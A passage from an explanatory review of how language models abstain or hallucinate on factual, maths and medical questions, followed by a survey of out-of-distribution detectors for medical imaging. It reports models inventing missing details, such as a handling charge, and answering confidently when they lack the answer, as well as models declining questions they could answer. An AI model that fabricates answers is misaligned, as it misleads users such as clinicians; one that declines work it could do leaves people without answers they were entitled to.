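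*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests a basic consistency check on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Right, one attempt | Right, with check | Wrong, one attempt | Wrong, with check |
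|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per hundred questions, but a quarter of the answers the model still gave were wrong (14 of 56). Two attempts can agree on the same mistake, just as the members of an ensemble can share one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce common human misconceptions as well as guess at random, and a misconception is likely to recur however many times the question is repeated. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found the same weakness in medicine. With agreement as the confidence score, the best models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, remained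 overconfident, and smaller models were worse.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations, rather than the model's words, as its input. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable maths problems. The probe estimated at each token whether the problem had an answer, and the researchers averaged its estimates over the reasoning so far. By the end of the reasoning, the averaged estimates classified more than 80% of problems correctly for most of the five models tested.

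Probes need access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet does not have. They also need labelled examples, and may work only on faults like those in the examples. A program generated the unanswerable problems by altering answerable ones, so a probe could have partly learned to detect the alterations.

The last approach is to *train the model to say "I don't know"*, by showing it examples or by rewarding it. But training can also make models less willing to admit ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences teaches models to sound certain, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage in Tülu 3, a family of models released with a copy from every stage. Training after the initial next-word stage made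 the models better at declining to answer overall, but not on questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made them worse at declining.

### Why grading can teach guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, begin their explanation of why models guess with the first stage of training, in which the model learns to continue text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they argue, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Their proof builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much a sample has missed. Capital cities appear often in the text, and models rarely get them wrong.

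The theorem applies to models that are still roughly calibrated. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that *hallucinations*, meaning plausible and confident falsehoods, are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, among them GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. On the factual questions described above, OpenAI's o4-mini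 scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong more than three quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

The obvious remedy is to deduct marks for errors, which is Chow's rule with the penalties expressed as exam marks. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Exams for people have long used such penalties. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) introduced the proposal to state the threshold in the question, so that the model can adjust to it, and to do this in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on.

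Stating the penalty for errors changes the models' behaviour. When the four models were told that an error would lose one point, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With the penalty stated, the agreement check improved every model's score. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

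The experiment shows that a useful safeguard can lower a headline score, but not that developers have rejected safeguards for that reason. The argument depends on that step, which is also the hardest one to test from outside. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold. A doctor who asks about a drug interaction does not specify how many refusals are as bad as one error, so the model has to infer this. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess", which may be more useful than either a bare answer or a refusal.

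### Knowledge and self-knowledge

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has since changed its main index of language models, a prominent ranking, to include a test that deducts points for wrong answers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists this test, AA-Omniscience, as one of nine in the index.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search, and their instructions tell them to answer only if confident. The net score is

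100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither gains nor loses points. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. It therefore measures how often the model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, and says nothing directly about how many of its answers are wrong.

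In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three of 36 models scored above zero as of November 2025. A program that abstained every time would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, with 39% of answers right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right, but its hallucination rate was 48% and it came first with a net score of 4.8. No model led in every field. Grok 4 did best on health and Claude 4.1 Opus on law.

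Scores then rose quickly. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a net score of 33, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20. In October the firm released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Figures for the new version come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Some cells in the table are approximations calculated from the published scores and rates.

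| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time instead of declining. Per hundred questions, it answered about 90 and got 22 of those wrong, a selective risk of about 24%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a selective risk of about 7% at a coverage of about 63%. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 got about nine more right than Carbon and 17 more wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half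 as much harm as a right answer does good, which is hard to imagine in a clinic.

Knowledge and self-knowledge can also change independently from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered more of the older questions correctly than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score stayed level. Artificial Analysis also reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

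A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question. In a September snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. Since Argon's net score was not among the top three, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It made very few errors but left unanswered many questions that Fable 5.1 would have got right.

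### When the question is at fault

AA-Omniscience covers only missing facts. AbstentionBench, released in June 2025, covers the faulty questions in the table at the start of this section. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tested 20 models on them, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had checked.

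The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but they almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a set of clinical cases with details missing. Model size hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

The most surprising result was that two *reasoning models*, trained to write out their working before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. For maths and science, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their working. Letting them reason for longer improved accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written instruction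 to the model helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, but later work supports it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers reasoning models from six families and again finds them worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions. The reasoning models also wrote at length on questions they should have declined. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, which suggests that the problem comes from how developers reward reasoning rather than from reasoning itself.

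*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that plan a robot's actions from an image and an instruction. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size again had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning effort reduced it. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the instruction mentioned an object that was not there, but 2.6% when it could refer to more than one object, so the models apparently detect a missing object more easily than an ambiguous instruction.

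The newest models are better at abstaining on some questions, but unevenly. *CausalDS* (2026) sets problems about cause and effect, some of which cannot be answered from the data. On one class of problems in its more realistic exam, ten of twelve models answered every answerable question correctly, but their abstention scores ranged from 20.5% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra was the only model with a perfect abstention score for that class on both exams. The way the task was put made a large difference to Claude Opus 4.8, which abstained correctly on 86.7% of the problems that asked whether an effect could be identified from the data, but on only 11.1% of those that asked for an estimate of the effect.

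A model that abstains often may do so largely regardless of the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering" and had two versions, one with the right answer among the other options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Eight models answered each version three times.

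| Model | Abstained when the right answer was present |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol | 0.0% and 0.2% |
| Two Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Three Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). A hospital that looked only at abstention rates would mostly learn how readily a model declines to answer in general, which varied widely even among OpenAI's three models.

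Wilcox and colleagues call it a false abstention when a model declines although the right answer is on the list. That is harsh when the model does not know the answer, because declining is then sensible. This lack of knowledge may also explain much of the small increase, since a model can only notice that an answer is missing if it would have recognised it. The questions are obscure, and even the best model, ChatGPT Astra, made the right choice only 54% of the time across both versions. The test therefore measures a mixture of knowledge and self-knowledge.

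### Unsolvable problems that models answer anyway

A reasoning model may fail to abstain because nothing in its processing distinguishes an unsolvable problem from a solvable one, or because it does not act on the difference. Liu and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They gave five openly available reasoning models maths problems with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing quantity or an undefined operation, and instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

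Some models failed by making up missing information, as when one added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. Others identified the flaw but kept reformulating the problem until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and demanded an answer. The models replied "I don't know" at one of these points in more than half of the cases where they had reasoned in circles, and in a smaller but still notable share of the cases where they had invented information. However, interrupting a model at many points gives it many chances to produce the right reply. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models usually identified the flaw. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the request told them that there was a flaw to find.

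The probes described above provide separate evidence because they involve no leading question. Their accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on, so the activations contained more and more information about whether the problem had an answer. This does not prove that the model uses that information, but Liu and colleagues showed that a system can. They monitored the activations during reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the activations indicated an unanswerable problem.

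On the main set of flawed problems, abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and from 54% to 78% for the best, Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on sound problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The best model still answered or failed to finish more than a fifth of the problems it should have declined. All five models are small by current standards, and their makers publish the internals, which the method requires.

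### Tests on medical questions

In medicine, patients leave out details and some questions have no good answer. *When silence is safer*, a review of abstention in healthcare, notes that language models often answer even when information is incomplete or a refusal would be more appropriate.

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that do well in medical exams also recognise their limits. The models had significant trouble adjusting their confidence and noticing when a problem could not be answered from the information given. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses the same 1,373 questions with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5, and argues that "metacognition" covers several abilities. A model might be more confident in its right answers than in its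 wrong ones and still fail to notice that the correct option is missing from the list. If so, a hospital cannot infer one ability from a good score on another.

Machcha and colleagues separated the effect of missing information from the effect of being allowed to abstain. They took multiple-choice questions from a collection based on medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions, and made four versions of each:

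| | No option to abstain | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| **Full question** | Original | Original with an extra option |
| **Key details removed** | Incomplete | Incomplete with an extra option |

GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed the details needed for the answer. The researchers then used conformal prediction to produce lists of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time, and treated a longer list as a sign of greater uncertainty.

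Most models became more uncertain when they were given the option to abstain, and this raised their uncertainty much more than removing the key details did. GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions, as its uncertainty did not always rise. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little or no consistent improvement in abstention. Part of the effect of offering abstention may be mechanical, since an extra option gives the model one more place to put its probability and adds one more possible entry to the list. The small effect of removing details is more worrying, because a doctor would want a model to become much less sure when the decisive symptom is missing from the case, whether or not the model can abstain.

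A system for clinical questions should still offer abstention as an explicit option. It should probably offer more than one kind, because sending every unanswered case to the same doctor wastes time. A blurred scan needs to be retaken, a missing body weight can be requested from the patient, and a sharp scan with an ambiguous shadow needs a radiologist.

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds this distinction into medical models that take both images and text. The model may answer, ask for clarification if the input is corrupted, or abstain if the case itself is uncertain. The researchers tested four such models on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs. Performance dropped sharply when they damaged the image, garbled the text or paired an image with the wrong text.

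Entropy was only weakly related to whether the answer was right, under every condition. A small network that took the model's internal activations as input improved AUROC by up to 6 to 8 percentage points over entropy-based scores, including semantic entropy. It needed one run of the model, while semantic entropy needs several. It could be adapted with fewer than 500 labelled examples but, like any probe, requires access to the model's internals.

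## How separate out-of-distribution detectors work and what they miss

A confidence score doesn't help when the model gives a wrong answer high confidence. An out-of-distribution detector scores the input instead of the answer, so it could in principle flag a knee scan sent to a chest X-ray model even when the model's confidence is high. But many detectors depend on the model they are meant to check.

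### How separate a detector is

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides detectors into two groups. *Internal* detectors use the main model's outputs or the values that its hidden layers compute. *External* detectors use a different model. Most internal detectors are *post-hoc*, meaning engineers can add them to a finished model, while others require changing how the model is trained. A hospital whose product returns only a diagnosis has to use an external detector.

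An external detector can also serve several programs. In *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) give the example of one program that measures brain volume and another that outlines lesions. Both could use the same detector, with a stricter threshold for the program that is less tolerant of poor images.

But external detectors aren't always independent of the main model. Anthony and colleagues count a detector called RealNVP as external, although they fitted it to features from the main model's layers. If those layers represent two different things in the same way, RealNVP can't tell them apart either. Even a detector with its own network usually learns from the same scans as the main model, so it treats whatever those scans contain as familiar.

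Full independence also has a drawback, because a detector that ignores the main model's labels has no information about which differences matter. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes "adjacent" OOD inputs, which share nearly all their features with familiar ones. An example is a photograph of a familiar face with an expression the model never learned. A chest X-ray that is ordinary except for a hairline fracture poses a similar problem. The usual near-OOD tests use inputs that overlap much less with familiar ones, so a good result on them is little evidence that a detector will catch such cases.

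### Distance from the training data

Before a network computes its logits, its last hidden layer turns the scan into a list of numbers called *features*. Scans with the same finding tend to have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new scan's features lie from those of the training scans.

The *Mahalanobis distance* is a common way to do this. The engineer runs the training scans through the network, computes the average features for each label, and measures how much the features vary around those averages. For a new scan x, the score is

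d(x) = min over labels c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here h(x) is the scan's features, μ_c is the average for label c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The detector flags the scan if even the nearest average is too far away.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary a lot in the training data. If two unrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, a scan that differs from the average by 10 on only the first feature scores 10²/100 = 1, while a scan that differs by 10 on only the second scores 10²/1 = 100.

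A *nearest-neighbour* detector finds the few training scans whose features are closest to the new scan's and uses their distance as the score. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it does not assume that each label's scans form a single cloud around an average. This helps if a label covers several distinct groups, such as pneumothorax with and without a chest drain. But the detector has to store the features of every training scan.

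### The energy score

Other internal detectors use the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps information which softmax throws away. With logits z_1 to z_K and the temperature set to 1, it is

negative energy = log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)].

A high value suggests a familiar input, because training tends to raise this sum on the training data. The pneumonia scan with logits of 4, 1 and 0.5 scores 4.08. If every logit were lower by 3, softmax would still give pneumonia 92.6%, but the score would fall to 1.08. In one real case, a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a confidence of 1.00 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

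Researchers often compare detectors at a threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, here called the *false-pass rate*. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, this rate averaged 33% with the energy score and 51% with softmax confidence. AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, hardly differed (0.919 against 0.909), so the benefit depends on where the threshold is set.

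The energy score can also fail far from the training data, for the same reason as softmax. In the toy network with logits of 2x and x, the negative energy is 2.3 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 10. The input x = 10 therefore looks more familiar than x = 1, even if all the training data lie near 1.

### Probability and reconstruction

A *density model* estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, and the detector flags improbable inputs. Graham and colleagues built one for 3D head CT scans, to screen inputs to a program that outlines bleeds in the brain. They trained it on 687 scans, all showing a bleed, because it was meant to flag scans unlike the program's training data, not unhealthy scans.

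One network compresses each scan into a sequence of 1,573 codes, each chosen from a list of 256. A second network, a transformer like those in language models, learns to predict each code from the ones before it. The score is the log-probability of the whole sequence:

log p(s) = log p(s_1) + log p(s_2 | s_1) + … + log p(s_1573 | s_1, …, s_1572).

If part of the brain is missing from the scan, the codes for that region are improbable given the rest, which lowers the total. The separate terms also show which region lowered it, so a radiographer could see why the system rejected the scan.

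The compression matters for accuracy as well as speed. When Graham and colleagues trained a transformer directly on the pixels of small pictures of clothes, it rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothes. When they compressed the images first, it rated the clothes as more probable. One explanation is that fine texture dominates the probability of raw pixels, and compression removes much of that texture.

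Other density models make the same mistake on medical images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested the density model GLOW on six medical datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.563 for near-OOD images and 0.354 for far-OOD ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means GLOW tended to rate images of the wrong type as more probable than images of the right type.

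Even a perfect density model might not be a good detector. Li and colleagues point out that, by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is new depend on a ratio:

p(x | new source) / p(x | familiar source).

The density model supplies only the denominator of the ratio. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, divided among ten breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that has learned how common each breed is will give a typical dog about a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. It would therefore rate dogs as far more suspicious than cats, although it was trained on both.

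A *reconstruction* detector compresses an input, rebuilds it and measures the difference, for example as the average squared error per pixel. A network trained on head scans should rebuild other images badly. But Graham and colleagues found that the errors for familiar and unfamiliar scans overlapped heavily, and some unfamiliar types had much smaller errors than the head scans. Adjusting for how dark the images were improved the separation for far-OOD scans but not for near-OOD ones.

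Abdi and colleagues avoid reconstruction by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise. They add noise to the input in five steps and measure how the model's estimate of that noise changes. One model for colour images and another for greyscale images achieved an average AUROC of 0.833 on near-OOD images and 0.937 on far-OOD images, both much higher than GLOW's.

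### Training on sample outliers

Hein and colleagues' training on noise images is an example of a broader method called *outlier exposure*. The developer collects images that the model should not recognise and trains it to be unsure about them. The training loss has two parts:

loss = average error on familiar images + α × average distance from equal probabilities on outliers.

The weight α sets how much the second part counts. Liu, Owens and colleagues used a version that pushes the energy of familiar images below one limit and the energy of outliers above another. With outliers from a huge collection of web images, the average false-pass rate fell from 33% to 3.3%.

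The result depends on which outliers the developer chooses. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar". The network then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In a separate test, outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new objects but not on handwritten digits.

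It also reduced the model's accuracy on its main task by more than 10% when images changed in ways that left the right answer the same. If a hospital adopted this method, its model might misread scans from a new machine that the original model could have read correctly.

### Wrong organs, wrong images and unknown tumours

Detectors do best when the input is plainly of the wrong type. Graham and colleagues tested theirs on ten kinds of scan that were not head CTs, including lung CTs and head MRIs, and its AUROC was 1.00 on every one. The program's own confidence could not replace the detector, because on these scans it sometimes marked bleeds as confidently as it marked real ones. Using an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout did not solve the problem. Checking the scan type in the file's header would be simpler, but Graham and colleagues report that headers in large clinical collections are sometimes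 misleading.

The detector was less consistent on damaged head scans. It recognised scans with the skull removed or the brightness greatly reduced, again with an AUROC of 1.00, but scored 0.49 on light noise and 0.55 on scans flipped from left to right. Graham and colleagues argue that these misses may not matter much, because the program made few false detections on such scans. That is reasonable for noise, but a flipped scan is more worrying because the program may outline the bleed correctly and still place it on the wrong side of the brain.

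*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) shows a similar gap between far and near OOD. Its density-based detector separated far-OOD images perfectly, but on near-OOD images its average AUROC was 0.902 and its false-pass rate was 29%.

A detector that only has to recognise the wrong type of image may not need a deep network. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical software company VUNO, compares two ways to check whether an image is an ordinary photograph of the back of the eye. One is a standard deep network. The other computes 39 simple measurements, such as how round the image is and whether its corners are dark, and passes them to a set of decision trees. Both had an AUROC of 1.000 in every test. At the lowest resolution, the simple method classified 99.9% of the external images correctly and the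 deep network 99.7%.

The test was fairly easy. Both methods were trained on thousands of examples of what to reject, including brain scans, teeth and skin photographs, so they learned to recognise known kinds of wrong image. Two of the four collections in the external test also appear among the listed training sources, although the paper describes the external images as unseen. 96% of the external images were of kinds the methods were supposed to reject, so a program that rejected everything would have been 96% accurate.

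The study also reports that the simple method is about six times faster, taking 31 milliseconds per image against the deep network's 183. But 173 of those 183 milliseconds were spent loading the image and the model, so the simple method would lose most of its speed advantage if a clinic kept the model in memory. The stronger argument for the simple method is that staff can understand why it rejected an image.

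Unknown tumours are a harder test. Some laboratories identify tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026), Alom, Tran and colleagues trained one network on 65 classes of sarcoma (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and another on 91 classes of brain tumour. They tested whether detectors built on each network's features could flag samples from the other collection as unfamiliar, excluding classes the two shared.

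Their preferred detector finds the main direction of the features for each tumour class and flags samples that do not line up with any of them. AUROC was 0.975 with brain tumours as the unfamiliar samples and 0.957 with sarcomas. In the first of these tests, nearest neighbours did almost as well:

| Detector | False-pass rate, brain tumours unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| One direction per class | 6.9% |
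| Nearest neighbours | 7.8% |
| Distance from the class averages (Mahalanobis) | 47.3% |

The paper gives two different AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.61 and 0.91, but it was worse than nearest neighbours on either figure.

Alom and colleagues also collected 33 patient samples that a classifier in clinical use had misclassified, all from tumours outside the training data. A neural-network classifier had given 14 of them a confidence above 90%, so a threshold at that level would have accepted them. The new detector separated the 33 samples from familiar sarcomas with an average AUROC of 0.976. The samples it wrongly labelled as familiar came from closely related tumours with similar genetic causes.

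This is good evidence that a detector can catch confident errors in medicine, but the 33 samples were chosen because a classifier had failed on them, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. The detector needs features from a neural network, which can be a different network from the classifier whose answers the laboratory reports. A laboratory could therefore train its own network and run the detector alongside a product whose internals it cannot see.

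### Why a new object can have familiar features

Separate detectors can still miss out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues argue that feature-based detectors respond to unusual features and confidence-based detectors to uncertainty about the label, and that an out-of-distribution input may produce neither.

In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks using features that dogs share, perhaps fur, and its training did not reward it for learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

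Li and colleagues tested how much information about novelty a network's features contain by building an *oracle*, a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no unfamiliar images to train on. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested them on images of other things. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their oracle could draw only a straight boundary, and a more flexible classifier might do better. A detector without any examples of the unfamiliar images would still be at a disadvantage.

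The second source of error is that detectors cannot identify which features to use. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most relevant directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so a hospital would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar scan it would receive to choose the right directions.

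Confidence-based detectors can mistake a familiar photograph for an unfamiliar one when it shows several objects, because several labels may be correct and the model is unsure which to choose. AUROC for separating such photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. Softmax confidence also often let unfamiliar images through, with an average false-pass rate of 66.5% across 14 models and three sets of these images.

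Some of these misses may be harmless. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag about 95% of the examples from a second dataset. But that dataset has the same task, with sentences from image captions, so the model may well have answered many of the examples correctly.

The usual improvements do not remove the problem. Combining features with confidence helped on some datasets but not consistently. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, but even the largest still had more than 5% error on the hardest dataset after the oracle had removed all it could. Methods based on uncertainty about a model's parameters, including ensembles, may get worse with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar examples accumulate while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. Li and colleagues found that detection got worse in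 this way in a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks.

Faulty tests explain some poor results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used near-OOD benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposedly unfamiliar images. Removing that class raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still supports Li and colleagues' main point, since it also found a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle on a different set of tests.

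The argument rules out a general guarantee, but a detector may still work well on a particular problem. In the DNA-methylation study, the features learned to tell sarcomas apart also happened to separate most brain tumours from sarcomas. Someone has to test the detector for each use, because good accuracy on familiar cases does not ensure that unfamiliar ones will be detected.

### Red ink and black ink

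Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a mole with ink before photographing it. Anthony and colleagues found that whether a detector flags the ink can depend on the ink's colour. They trained classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions on images without ink, rulers or colour charts, and tested whether detectors flagged images that contained ink or a chart. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although one might expect black ink to be easier to detect because it looks less like a skin lesion.

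In a study of 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, researchers labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the ink or chart in them. Most detectors did worse when this colour differed from that of the region the model needed to examine. The researchers call this the *invisible gorilla effect*, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

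The skin images could have differed in other ways, so the researchers digitally recoloured the charts. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-like colours. A test on chest X-rays gives stronger evidence that the main model's task matters. The researchers trained models to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The detector was better at finding bright squares. When they darkened the hearts and trained new models, the detector was better at finding dark squares.

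The effect was larger for detectors that use features from the hidden layers. On the real skin images, their AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for the dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 points for confidence-based detectors. The choice of the best detector can therefore depend on the ink:

| Detector | AUROC, red ink | AUROC, green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (features) | 0.86 | 0.70 |
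| GradNorm (confidence) | 0.76 | 0.72 |

These misses matter because the ink also reduced the classifier's diagnostic accuracy, by 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how detectors weight features. A skin classifier's features vary a lot with colour, even among ordinary images. The Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by the usual variation, so a large change in colour adds little to the score, as a difference of 10 added only 1 in the example with a variance of 100. In one layer of the network, the directions that best separated similar from dissimilar ink colours tended to be those with the most variation (a rank correlation of 0.47).

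They then used the colour charts to find the five directions most sensitive to colour and removed them from the features. This narrowed the gap between ink colours for several detectors, which supports the explanation. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

But the classifier's feature weights can't be the whole explanation, because some external detectors that never use its features also did worse on dissimilar colours, including one trained to find patches pasted in from other images. The repair also needs labelled examples of coloured objects that the model was not trained on, so it may not help with a problem nobody has anticipated.

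The published figures are also more favourable than a clinic could expect, because Anthony and colleagues reported the settings that worked best for each kind of ink or chart, including which layer of the network to use. A clinic would have to choose the layer before seeing the ink, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

### Setting the threshold without examples

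The same difficulty applies to every setting of a detector, including the threshold. Developers often tune detectors on images they have chosen to represent unfamiliar inputs. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) object that such images may be unavailable or may not resemble what the system will encounter. Their method tunes a detector using only the main model's training data. It consistently beat simpler methods with the same restriction when detectors had many settings, but performed only about as well when they had few.

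A hospital also cannot simply pick the detector with the best published results. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on tissue slides, endoscopy images and MRI scans, and found that the best ones for everyday photographs are likely to be a poor choice for medical images.

Some studies use the test images themselves to set the threshold. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes choosing a threshold at which the detector correctly classifies, for example, 95% of the out-of-distribution test data. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a hospital has no such data for a disease it has never seen.

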